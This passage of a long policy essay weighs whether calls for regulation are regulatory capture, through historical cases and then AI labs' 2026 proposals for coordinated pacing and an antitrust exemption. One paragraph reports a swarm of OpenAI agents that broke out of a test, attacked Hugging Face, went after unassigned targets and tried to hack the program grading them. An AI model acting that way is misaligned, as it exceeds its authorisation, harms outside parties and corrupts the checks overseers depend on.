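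They admit that their standard may miss some real cases. Their closest example to a clear case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler used to illustrate entry control, but even there they find industry intent hard to prove. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* objects that probably no case would satisfy the definition uncontroversially, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter has since suggested in ProMarket that researchers could use the statutes Congress has passed to define the public interest. That works when an industry gets an agency to depart from its statute, but not when the industry helped write the statute, which is what critics fear with AI.

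Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if lobbying has made a rule worse but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the rule. They also distinguish capture that tightens rules from capture that loosens them. They call the loosening kind "corrosive" and think it accounts for most of the plausible cases of recent decades. They suggest that companies find it easier to agree on lower costs for everybody than on a barrier that protects some of them from the others.

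### Philip Morris asks for regulation

The best evidence of motive comes from tobacco, because a legal settlement made the companies' internal papers public. For *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone (2005) searched the archive for documents dated from October 1998 onward and found more than 18,000, about 3,000 of them relevant.

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Soon after winning, Philip Morris announced that it wanted regulation. It said publicly that the industry would benefit from "the increased predictability that comes with knowing what the rules are".

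Before giving many details, the company commissioned twelve focus groups to find out which explanations people would believe. Participants found business reasons more plausible than moral ones. A national poll confirmed this, and in an internal memo the company settled on stability, predictability and uniformity as core messages. People tend to trust a company more when it admits to a selfish reason, but this company used market research to choose the reason it gave.

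Steve Parrish, the senior vice president for corporate affairs, gave the board of directors a fuller explanation in March 2001. He said that supporting regulation was part of a plan to make Philip Morris look like a normal, legitimate corporation and end its isolation. In the company's polling that month, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of it fell from 50 to 35 percent when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. Executives also thought that some law was coming anyway and that a Republican Congress would write a milder one. The idea was older than the court victory. Anne Landman, writing for the campaign site PR Watch, describes a memo in which Mark Berlind, a Philip Morris lawyer who held his regulatory post in 1998, recommended seeking regulation to preserve a system in which adults may accept the risks of smoking.

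Philip Morris's private demands are more revealing than its reasons. A 1965 federal law stopped states from requiring their own warning labels, and courts had read it as blocking some lawsuits against cigarette makers. When Senate staff drafted a bill to repeal this protection, the company's chief lobbyist told them that the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill. Philip Morris's published paper on its regulatory aims didn't mention its demand to keep the protection. Parrish told the *Washington Post* that the company had "significant problems" with a House bill and did not back it, while its public relations firm was apparently preparing talking points and letters for the bill's sponsor. A company lawyer told a congressman that the other tobacco companies' opposition helped because it made the effort look less "pro-tobacco".

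This is strong evidence of intent and action. But the motives in the documents are a better reputation, protection from lawsuits and a milder law. McDaniel and Malone do not report a plan to shut out competitors. Anti-smoking funds paid for part of their research, and most of the documents they used date from 2000 and 2001, so they do not cover the later bargaining.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. Philip Morris supported the law and its main rivals opposed it. PR Watch said in *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing* for regulation that the proposed rules gave the company "many, and probably most," of the measures it preferred. A comparison with what Philip Morris had asked for in 2001 suggests its lobbyists were less successful than that.

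| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | The 2009 law |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Text only, on 25 percent of the pack | Text and pictures on half of the front and back, though lawsuits held up the pictures for years |
| "Light" and similar labels | Keep them | Banned unless the FDA approves them |
| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it or to make cigarettes taste bad | The FDA can't reduce nicotine to zero but can set other standards |
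| Claims of reduced risk | Judge them by the benefit to individual smokers | Judge them by the effect on the whole population, including people who might start smoking or put off quitting |

So Philip Morris backed a law much stricter than the one it had wanted. It may have decided that a better reputation was worth the stricter rules. Or, as the market leader, it may have seen that the law would make established brands harder to challenge, because it restricted advertising and required FDA authorization for new cigarettes. Competitors called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, after Philip Morris's best-selling cigarette. But the company already sold about half of all American cigarettes, and smoking was declining, so its later market share is weak evidence of the law's effect.

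By the Carpenter and Moss standard, the industry's intent is clear, but it isn't clear that policy shifted away from the public interest. The Supreme Court's ruling had left the FDA with no authority over cigarettes, so a law that gave it some was by most accounts good for the public, even if lobbying made it less so. That would be weak capture at most.

### The Chicago packers and meat inspection

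The history of the 1906 US meat inspection law is more complicated than either the textbook account or the historian Gabriel Kolko's alternative. In the textbook account, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* shocked Americans into demanding meat inspection. Kolko argued in 1963 that the big Chicago meatpackers had wanted inspection in order to form a cartel with the government's help.

The first pressure for meat inspection came partly from the large packers' competitors. Libecap's *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust* (1991) links the Meat Inspection Act of 1891 to complaints from local slaughterhouses, which were losing customers to cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago, and from farmers who had to sell their livestock to the large packers. *Meat packing*, a page on the libertarian site Mises Wiki, quotes him as finding no sign that beef was causing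 serious health problems in those years. If he is right, threatened small firms were using a health scare against larger, more efficient rivals. People who cite meat inspection as a case of big business shutting out small business rarely mention this.

*Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) recounts how the packers then turned the rules to their advantage. Newman, an economist and fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute, thinks both inspection laws served special interests, but he rejects Kolko's claim that the packers lobbied for a cartel. They mostly reacted to other people's bills. In 1890, for example, an Armour & Co. lobbyist persuaded congressmen to let officials inspect meat at the Chicago plants instead of at the port, and to require inspection of salted pork only when the importing country demanded it.

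The 1891 law provided meat inspection at the taxpayer's expense, and the inspection bureau spent most of the money on large firms. Philip Armour said publicly that there was "no objection to it on our part". The government's mark of quality let the packers charge an extra eighth to a quarter of a cent for each product. But inspectors also condemned diseased animals, and the packers bore that loss while uninspected competitors did not. The packers secretly sold some of the condemned meat domestically until Congress made that punishable in 1895.

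Meat sales fell after *The Jungle* appeared, and Senator Albert Beveridge proposed stricter inspection that the packers would have to pay for. The packers were open about their commercial interest. J. Ogden Armour wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that evading inspection would be "from the purely commercial viewpoint, suicidal" (quoted by Mises Wire). Thomas Wilson, who spoke for the packers at the House hearings, said they had no objection to more inspectors "provided we do not have to pay for them". He complained that small firms outside the system had "a tremendous advantage" because they paid for neither inspection nor condemned meat. The final law kept the taxpayer funding and extended inspection to all meat sold across state lines.

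In this case, a large industry asked Congress to impose on its small competitors a burden that it already carried. It wanted to end a disadvantage, which is slightly different from wanting to create an advantage, though the difference may not have mattered to the small competitors.

Newman reports that the number of interstate meatpackers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. Over the same years, Armour & Co.'s profits rose from 6 to more than 9 percent of its net worth, and the industry estimated that the law had added three to five cents a pound to the price of meat, about a quarter of the total price. These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group. Some of the missing 623 firms may have kept selling within their own states, because the Agriculture Department had a limited budget and stopped firms from selling across state lines if they seemed too small to justify an inspector.

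That detail suggests how the packers' lobbying could have caused the damage. If firms had paid for their own inspection, as Beveridge wanted, the department would have had less reason to ration it. The packers had seen the government favour large plants since 1891, so they may have foreseen the rationing, but Newman's account doesn't show that they did.

The big packers' advantage also faded. Helped by wartime demand, their share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60 percent in 1908 to 69 percent in 1919, but it fell to 58 percent by 1929. Refrigerated trucks had moved slaughtering closer to the ranches, and grocery stores had begun buying directly from small packers.

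Whether this was capture depends on how much inspection helped. Newman concedes that destroying diseased meat improved the meat supply, but he thinks thorough cooking would have dealt with most of the danger more cheaply. The economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, whom he cites often, think the same laws served the public.

### Mattel and compulsory toy tests

The toy industry did something similar a century later, though the evidence about motive is much thinner. In 2007 Mattel recalled millions of toys, some because of lead paint and many more because of small magnets. The industry's trade association, to which Mattel belonged, then asked the federal government for mandatory safety tests to restore parents' confidence.

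The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 required makers of children's products to have them tested by outside laboratories. A company could use its own laboratory if the testers were sufficiently protected from interference, and the regulator approved several of Mattel's. Small workshops had to pay for outside testing, though they had played no part in the recalls that prompted the law. Makers of handmade toys, who sell few copies of each design, protested that the law would ruin them. Congress relaxed the testing rules for small batches in 2011.

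Permission to use in-house laboratories is the kind of detail Yandle's bootleggers would care about. But there is no public archive of Mattel's papers like the one for the tobacco industry, and a company that had just frightened its customers had good reason to want tests even if every competitor could afford them.

### Share prices and the cotton-dust standard

Economists have also tried to measure who gains from a rule without asking about motives. In an event study, they compare the change in a company's share price when news of a rule arrives with the change they would expect from the movement of the whole market. If investors expect the rule to hurt small competitors most, large firms' shares should do better than predicted.

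The best-known dispute of this kind concerns cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limit on the dust in 1978. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, studied the monthly share returns of fourteen textile firms over twelve months, and their results suggested that the larger cotton firms gained. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, studied seventeen events in the standard's history. No single event moved share prices by a statistically significant amount. Together, the price movements suggested that investors expected the standard either to harm the industry or to make no difference, and larger firms had no advantage.

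The second design seems better, because a twelve-month window also picks up everything else that affected textile firms that year. But news about a rule leaks out slowly, so investors may have adjusted before each official step. Whichever design is better, a result that depends on the choice of dates is weak evidence for a general theory.

Even if Maloney and McCormick were right about the gains, that would not show that the large firms sought the standard. The textile makers' trade association fought it up to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1981. A trade association can hide a split between its large and small members, but the lawsuit is still some evidence that the large firms did not want the standard.

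The economist Kip Viscusi offered a subtler account in 1992. He observed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the cotton dust standard once they had complied with it, presumably because the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms' silence could equally reflect inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing anything in Washington. Viscusi's suggestion is still plausible, because a company may sincerely oppose a rule before it has spent the money to comply and sincerely defend it afterwards, without having planned to use it against competitors. *Cotton dust regulation*, an earlier assessment, found that the standard improved workers' health at a much lower cost than expected, though the cost still far exceeded estimates of what the improvement was worth.

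Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas made a bolder claim in a 1987 study of workplace safety and environmental rules. They estimated the rules' effects on wages and profits, found that the burden fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in the Southern states, and concluded that regulation had become "a predatory device". They argued that the uneven costs were not an innocent by-product, because the agencies enforced the rules in ways that made the unevenness worse and Congress took no interest in correcting it.

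Carpenter and Moss cite the study as an example of drawing a vast inference from a statistical association. Uneven enforcement is better evidence of purpose than uneven cost, since an agency can choose whom to inspect. But it is evidence of what officials and legislators intended. To show that the large firms were behind it, someone would need evidence that the firms had asked for it.

### Europe's privacy law

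More recent evidence about the effects of regulation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in the European Union on May 25, 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied its effect on the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media buttons. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018, using a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted.

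A week after the law took effect, the sites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15 percent, with three quarters of the fall coming within two days of the deadline. Concentration, a measure of how far a few large suppliers dominate the market, rose by 17 percent. Most of the increase came from Google and Facebook, which could gain share without winning new customers. For example, if Google provides 30 of the 100 services that a group of sites uses, and the sites drop 15 services from other suppliers, Google's share rises from 30 to about 35 percent.

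The websites apparently kept the large suppliers because they offered a better product or seemed legally safer. The small suppliers' own compliance costs may therefore have contributed little to their loss of business, and exempting them from the law might not have helped much if their customers still feared the fines.

By the end of 2018, both overall figures were back where they had started. Part of the effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Sites' use of advertising suppliers had dropped by 24 percent and was still down 6 percent, while concentration among those suppliers had risen by 25 percent and was still up 6 percent. In some other categories, sites were using more suppliers than before the law, and their use of privacy-related ones had more than doubled. The rebound is hard to interpret because the use of suppliers had been growing for years,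 regulators had issued hardly any fines and there was no clean comparison group, so Johnson and colleagues put more weight on the first weeks. They had no price data, so they can't say whether customers paid more.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) report much larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimate that the law eventually reduces the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

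Two Oxford computer scientists, Kollnig and Binns (2022), objected within days. They point out in *Response* that Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time. Nearly 117,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March, eight weeks before the law took effect, and another half a million were gone by the end of April. Apple's store, which also served Europeans and was subject to the same law, had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies and judged that the timing didn't fit, but according to Kollnig and Binns they missed this one.

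The objection seriously weakens the estimate of how many apps left, but it does less to explain why so few new ones arrived. Kollnig and Binns suggest that stricter reviews and a new search method discouraged developers. They may be right, but they don't measure this effect, and they accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable. A barrier to entry would reduce the number of new apps, so the halving is worth taking seriously, though not as a precise estimate.

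Neither study examines who lobbied for the GDPR. In March 2019, after the GDPR had taken effect, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services, and said it would be good if more countries adopted laws like the GDPR. Facebook could see from its own figures that it had gained ground on smaller suppliers under the GDPR, at least for a few months.

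Zuckerberg also had a reason to ask for regulation that was unrelated to competitors. Facebook had spent the previous year under attack because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users. Philip Morris's polls had shown how much asking for regulation could help an unpopular company. Congress passed no general privacy law in the five years after Zuckerberg's appeal, so there is no American effect to measure. The European gain and his request for similar laws elsewhere are both documented, but the gain doesn't establish why he made the request.

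## The request to let laboratories slow down together without breaking antitrust law

Philip Morris, the meatpackers and Facebook asked governments to impose rules. In September 2026 Amodei asked for rules too, but he also wanted government support so that competing laboratories could agree to slow down. The companies call this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of frontier models, usually together. Competition law forbids most agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so the laboratories would probably need an antitrust exemption. Both frightened companies and companies hoping to form a cartel would want an exemption, so a lot depends on its terms.

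### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun speeding up its own development around the summer (recursive self-improvement). The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

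He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about making powerful AI safe. Now he thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, Anthropic alone would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei named METR, an institute that tests what AI systems can do, as an example. In the second, frontier companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law would otherwise be an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China. Companies would keep training models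 throughout, but more slowly.

The essay appeared on September 12, days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a blog post that describes existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department. One would expect rivals to agree this quickly if they were all alarmed, but also if they all stood to make more money.

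The Trump administration took the second view. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Trump had already called talk of risks to humanity a hoax. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks had accused Amodei in August of wanting a DMV for AI, a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. In the same quarrel, Amodei wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation leads to regulatory capture, while people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple, because the effect depends on what the regulation contains.

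### Why competition law forbids it

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harms. They condemn a few kinds without considering the justification, and an agreement to limit output is the standard example. Anthropic had already said it would probably slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did the same when Felstead (2026) published *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* in June. He concluded that a court might well treat a joint pause as a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

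Safety may not work as a defence even if a court agrees to weigh it. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be kinder to AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But lawyers would have to advise a company before any court had ruled, knowing that private plaintiffs can win triple damages and state attorneys general can sue even when federal officials choose not to.

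The companies' legal risk depends on how they arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, other developers stop work on similar models, and all of them resume after meeting set safety thresholds. The risk is low if each laboratory makes its own decision, because there is no agreement, and high if they sign a contract to stop. They could also each hire the same auditor to run the tests and call the pauses, which would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. A pause needs commitments, notifications, verification and penalties to work, but a plaintiff could use each of these as evidence of an illegal agreement.

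An American exemption wouldn't settle the matter abroad, either. Constantin points out that Europe has nobody to ask for one.

### How the laboratories could profit

A small model shows why antitrust law is so strict about agreements between competitors. In it, three equal firms sell the same product and have no running costs. The price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell.

| | Units sold by each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
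|---|---|---|---|
| The firms compete | 25 | 25 | 625 |
| They restrict output together | 16.7 | 50 | 833 |
| One firm secretly breaks the agreement | 33.3 for the cheat, 16.7 for the others | 33.3 | 1,111 for the cheat, 556 for the others |

When the firms compete, each keeps selling until another unit would lower the price enough to cancel the gain. When they agree to restrict output, they sell a third less at twice the price, and their combined profit rises by 625. Their customers lose about 1,560, partly by paying more and partly by going without. The agreement leaves society about 940 worse off unless it prevents another harm worth at least that much. The reduction in danger from a safety agreement would likewise have to be worth at least as much as the net loss the agreement caused.

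Amodei proposes to limit how fast models improve, not how much companies sell. A slowdown would probably still keep prices up, because a laboratory can charge more for a model when nobody is about to release a better one. Anthropic would presumably have had to cut its prices less in the third quarter if its rivals had offered weaker models.

The firms could gain from an agreement to slow down even if prices stayed the same. Suppose each of the three competing firms spends 200 of its 625 on training, because any firm that spent less would fall behind and lose its customers. If they all agree to spend 100, none falls behind, and each sells as much as before at the same price while its profit rises from 425 to 525. An official who watched only prices would miss the harm to customers, who would eventually get worse products than they would have had without the agreement.

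OpenAI's revenue and operating loss imply costs of about $23.5 billion last quarter, so a slowdown that cut those costs by a tenth would save it more than $2 billion a quarter. A company with heavy losses and trouble raising money might welcome an agreed slowdown whatever it thought about the dangers of AI.

### What a slowdown would cost the leader

Anthropic's position is different because it is ahead, as Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he grants that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he notes that Amodei is asking everyone to slow down while running the leading company.

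Whether a leader gains from a slowdown depends on what happens to its lead. Suppose one of the three firms has a better system, so it still has no running costs while its two competitors pay 20 for every unit they sell. If all three compete, the leader earns 1,225 and the others earn 225 each. If a slowdown let the others catch up completely, the leader's profit would fall to 625, and even if the three also formed a successful cartel to restrict output, it would earn only 833.

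A selfish leader would want a slowdown that preserved its lead. Limiting every company's rate of progress, as Amodei suggested in September, would roughly do that. But in a second essay at the end of November, he also called for blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). As long as Anthropic has the most capable model, that rule would stop Anthropic first, while its competitors could keep catching up.

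This counts in his favour. So does his statement, reported by Fortune in August, that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". But slowing down all the frontier companies at once would save them money on training, so the statement doesn't refute that part of the cartel charge. Amodei also wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, a company's support for coordinated pacing doesn't show that it is willing to give anything up.

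The leading company also has to worry about companies that don't join. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up and leave everyone less safe. If they caught up, Anthropic's sales would suffer too, so its safety argument for including every developer is hard to tell apart from its commercial one.

### Terms that would separate a safety agreement from a cartel

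Who decides when to slow down probably matters most. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that obliges developers to stop when their models reach specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. It would also make an exemption for private agreements largely unnecessary. He thought such a law unlikely in the near term, but a company's attitude to the idea is a useful test of its motives. A company that wants the slowdown for safety should accept a public order about as readily as a private agreement, while one that wants a cartel would prefer to control the terms. Amodei proposed legislation in November, which again counts in his favour.

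A ban on discussing prices and customers is an obvious condition, but it wouldn't be enough, because companies can agree to train less without mentioning a price. Officials could therefore require them to spend what they save on safety research. It would also help if the agreement lapsed after six months unless a public body renewed it. The companies would then have to keep showing that the danger was real, and they would have less time to profit from weaker competition.

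In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a panel of antitrust experts' answers about an agreement to slow down. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the competition agencies would be useful. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but also warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another distrusted the idea of letting agencies trade competition against safety, because advocates of other social goals would soon demand the same treatment. The Chamber is a business lobby and quoted the experts anonymously, but their caution doesn't seem to favour the large laboratories.

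Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They still want the companies to hold safety talks, and they propose a way to structure those talks until Washington provides better leadership. Their position shows that people can take the danger seriously and still reject the exemption, which makes it harder for the laboratories to present the exemption as necessary for safety.

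Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on July 23, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, so the bill was not an answer to his request. They presented it as protection against Chinese spying, according to Banks's office in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). The bill would let companies share information and help each other when adversaries try to steal American models, turn them into weapons or copy them through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

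The bill's protection is narrow. The summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), states that companies must notify the Justice Department in writing before they act together and remain liable for coordinating on anything else. Price-fixing and dividing up markets stay illegal. PolicyRisk adds that a company sued under antitrust law would have to prove it acted in good faith and only for security, and that the attorney general could still ask a court to stop it. As described, the bill would probably not protect laboratories that delayed their next models because the models themselves might misbehave.

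The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and had not had a vote by late August. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill. The companies wanted a broad exemption, according to Law360.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as also opposing broad preemption of state laws and any weakening of liability, both of which a self-interested company would want. Amodei thinks a company that obeys a federal AI law should still have to pay for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate, strongly agrees on both points.

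### Whether embedded evaluators would be independent

Any joint slowdown would depend on someone checking that the laboratories had slowed down. In the model above, a firm that secretly breaks the agreement earns 1,111, a third more than the 833 it gets by keeping to it. Embedded evaluators could catch a laboratory that cheated, and Amodei describes them as the key to verifying any commitment to pacing. But a cartel also needs to check that its members comply, and evaluators who told each laboratory what its rivals were training would help the companies enforce one. The evaluators should therefore probably report to a public body and keep commercial details from competitors.

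Most critics worry about the opposite problem, that the evaluators would be too weak. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine anyone. Trent objects, as his title suggests, that the laboratories would control the evaluators. A company that invites an evaluator in can also ask it to leave, so an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism.

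METR has been willing to examine a laboratory's failures in public, though. In August it published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which Amodei cited when he described OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". Outsiders who see how a company trains its models may notice problems that tests of the finished product would miss. If the company ignores their advice, they can at least make it harder for the company to claim ignorance later.

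Amodei has since accepted part of the objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and he listed embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation. Ortutay reports that Amodei also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organizations they license. A law could make obstructing an evaluator an offence, which would supply the penalties Karpf says are missing. It would also have to settle who picks and pays the evaluators. In its June framework, Anthropic suggested assigning outside testers at random and paying them from pooled funds, and lawmakers could do the same for embedded evaluators.

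### What two laboratories did without an exemption

A laboratory that slows down by itself breaks no antitrust law, and two laboratories say they have done so. If their decisions to slow down were costly signals, those decisions are better evidence of sincerity than the laboratories' essays. A costly signal is an act that is credible because it would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it.

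In September, OpenAI mentioned its training pause while the Associated Press was asking about its motives, so it had a reason to bring the pause up. To work out what the pause cost, an outsider would need to know how long it lasted and which models it affected. The pause didn't stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.2 that autumn. Revenue was flat afterward, seemingly more because customers disliked the model than because of any delay.

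Anthropic has given more detail. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Customers can still buy the current models, but Anthropic must be losing some sales because it also postponed the general release of some advanced models that didn't meet its standards (Prokerala, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*).

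Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If it kept rising by that much every quarter, and all the growth came from new models, a six-week delay would reduce its revenue by about $2.5 billion a quarter until it caught up. This rough estimate is almost certainly too high, since existing models also win new customers. Anthropic was short of computing power in the third quarter, and it could use some of its training capacity to serve those customers.

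Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, for the same reasons that the cotton-dust studies were hard to interpret, and buyers may have been reacting to something else. If they did like the delay, it was a poor costly signal, at least with respect to shareholders, because it didn't lower the value of their shares.

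Karpf complained in September that Amodei was very worried about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", meaning its first sale of shares. The complaint has some merit, because money from investors pays for computing power. Anthropic announced the training delay eleven days after its shares began trading, so the announcement can't have been a stunt to raise the price it got for them, but it also couldn't lower that price.

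Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this delay hopelessly small. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point he fears, the waits would add only 84 days in total.

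Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to impose a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. A company that feared losing customers to less careful rivals would choose a short wait when acting alone and a long one when everybody had to wait, but so would a company that wanted to hold its rivals back. The choice fits Amodei's claim that competition stops laboratories from slowing down much on their own. But Anthropic delayed a training run for at least six weeks without an antitrust exemption, so antitrust law can't be the only thing that keeps the laboratories moving so fast.

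## Asking for protection from Chinese and open-weight models

If the American laboratories slowed down together, they would still have to compete with Chinese developers, who charge less. Chinese developers also often publish their models as open weights, which other companies can run without paying them. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked Washington for measures that would hold Chinese developers back, mainly on national security grounds. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the big laboratories' warnings have come while cheaper Chinese models were taking away their commercial advantage.

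Most of these measures would cost the American laboratories very little. A testing rule raises a laboratory's own costs along with its competitors', but a limit on chip sales to China raises only the competitors' costs. Such a limit easily meets Salop and Scheffman's condition for profiting from rivals' higher costs, so the fact that a laboratory would gain is almost no evidence of why it asked for the limit. Comparing each measure with the threat its supporters describe is more useful. If the measure covers much more than that threat, protection from competitors becomes a better explanation.

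### How much cheaper the Chinese models are, and who uses them

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese models. The chairs found that companies choose the models because they are "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive with leading American systems". Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the main website for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.

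Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, or never use it at all. The committees' case studies describe actual use. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on one from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. DoorDash reported more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, though it counted any that had cost at least $5,000 to run. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so an American laboratory can lose a customer without any Chinese company gaining revenue.

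The price gap between Chinese and US models varies a lot. It can reach 90 percent, according to TechRadar's *Chinese AI models threaten US industry by being up to 90% cheaper*. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) reports that the leading Chinese models may also cost about a tenth as much to train. *The Price of Intelligence* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Chinese laboratories cut some prices by as much as 99 percent in the six months to November, but that at least one has begun charging frontier prices.

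American prices have fallen too. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reports that OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent and that Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for another, Sonnet 5. After an 80 percent cut, OpenAI has to sell five times as much of Luna to earn the same revenue. Price cuts and discounts took $600 million off Anthropic's growth in the third quarter. Chinese competition can't account for all of that, because the American laboratories also undercut each other, but it is a large enough threat to give both companies a strong reason to want help.

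### What the two laboratories asked for in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek alarmed Silicon Valley with R1, an open-weight model that could compete with American ones. In March both companies answered a White House request for ideas about AI policy. Their proposals on China overlapped less than critics tend to assume.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | Keep the existing controls and perhaps extend them | Extend controls to the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China |
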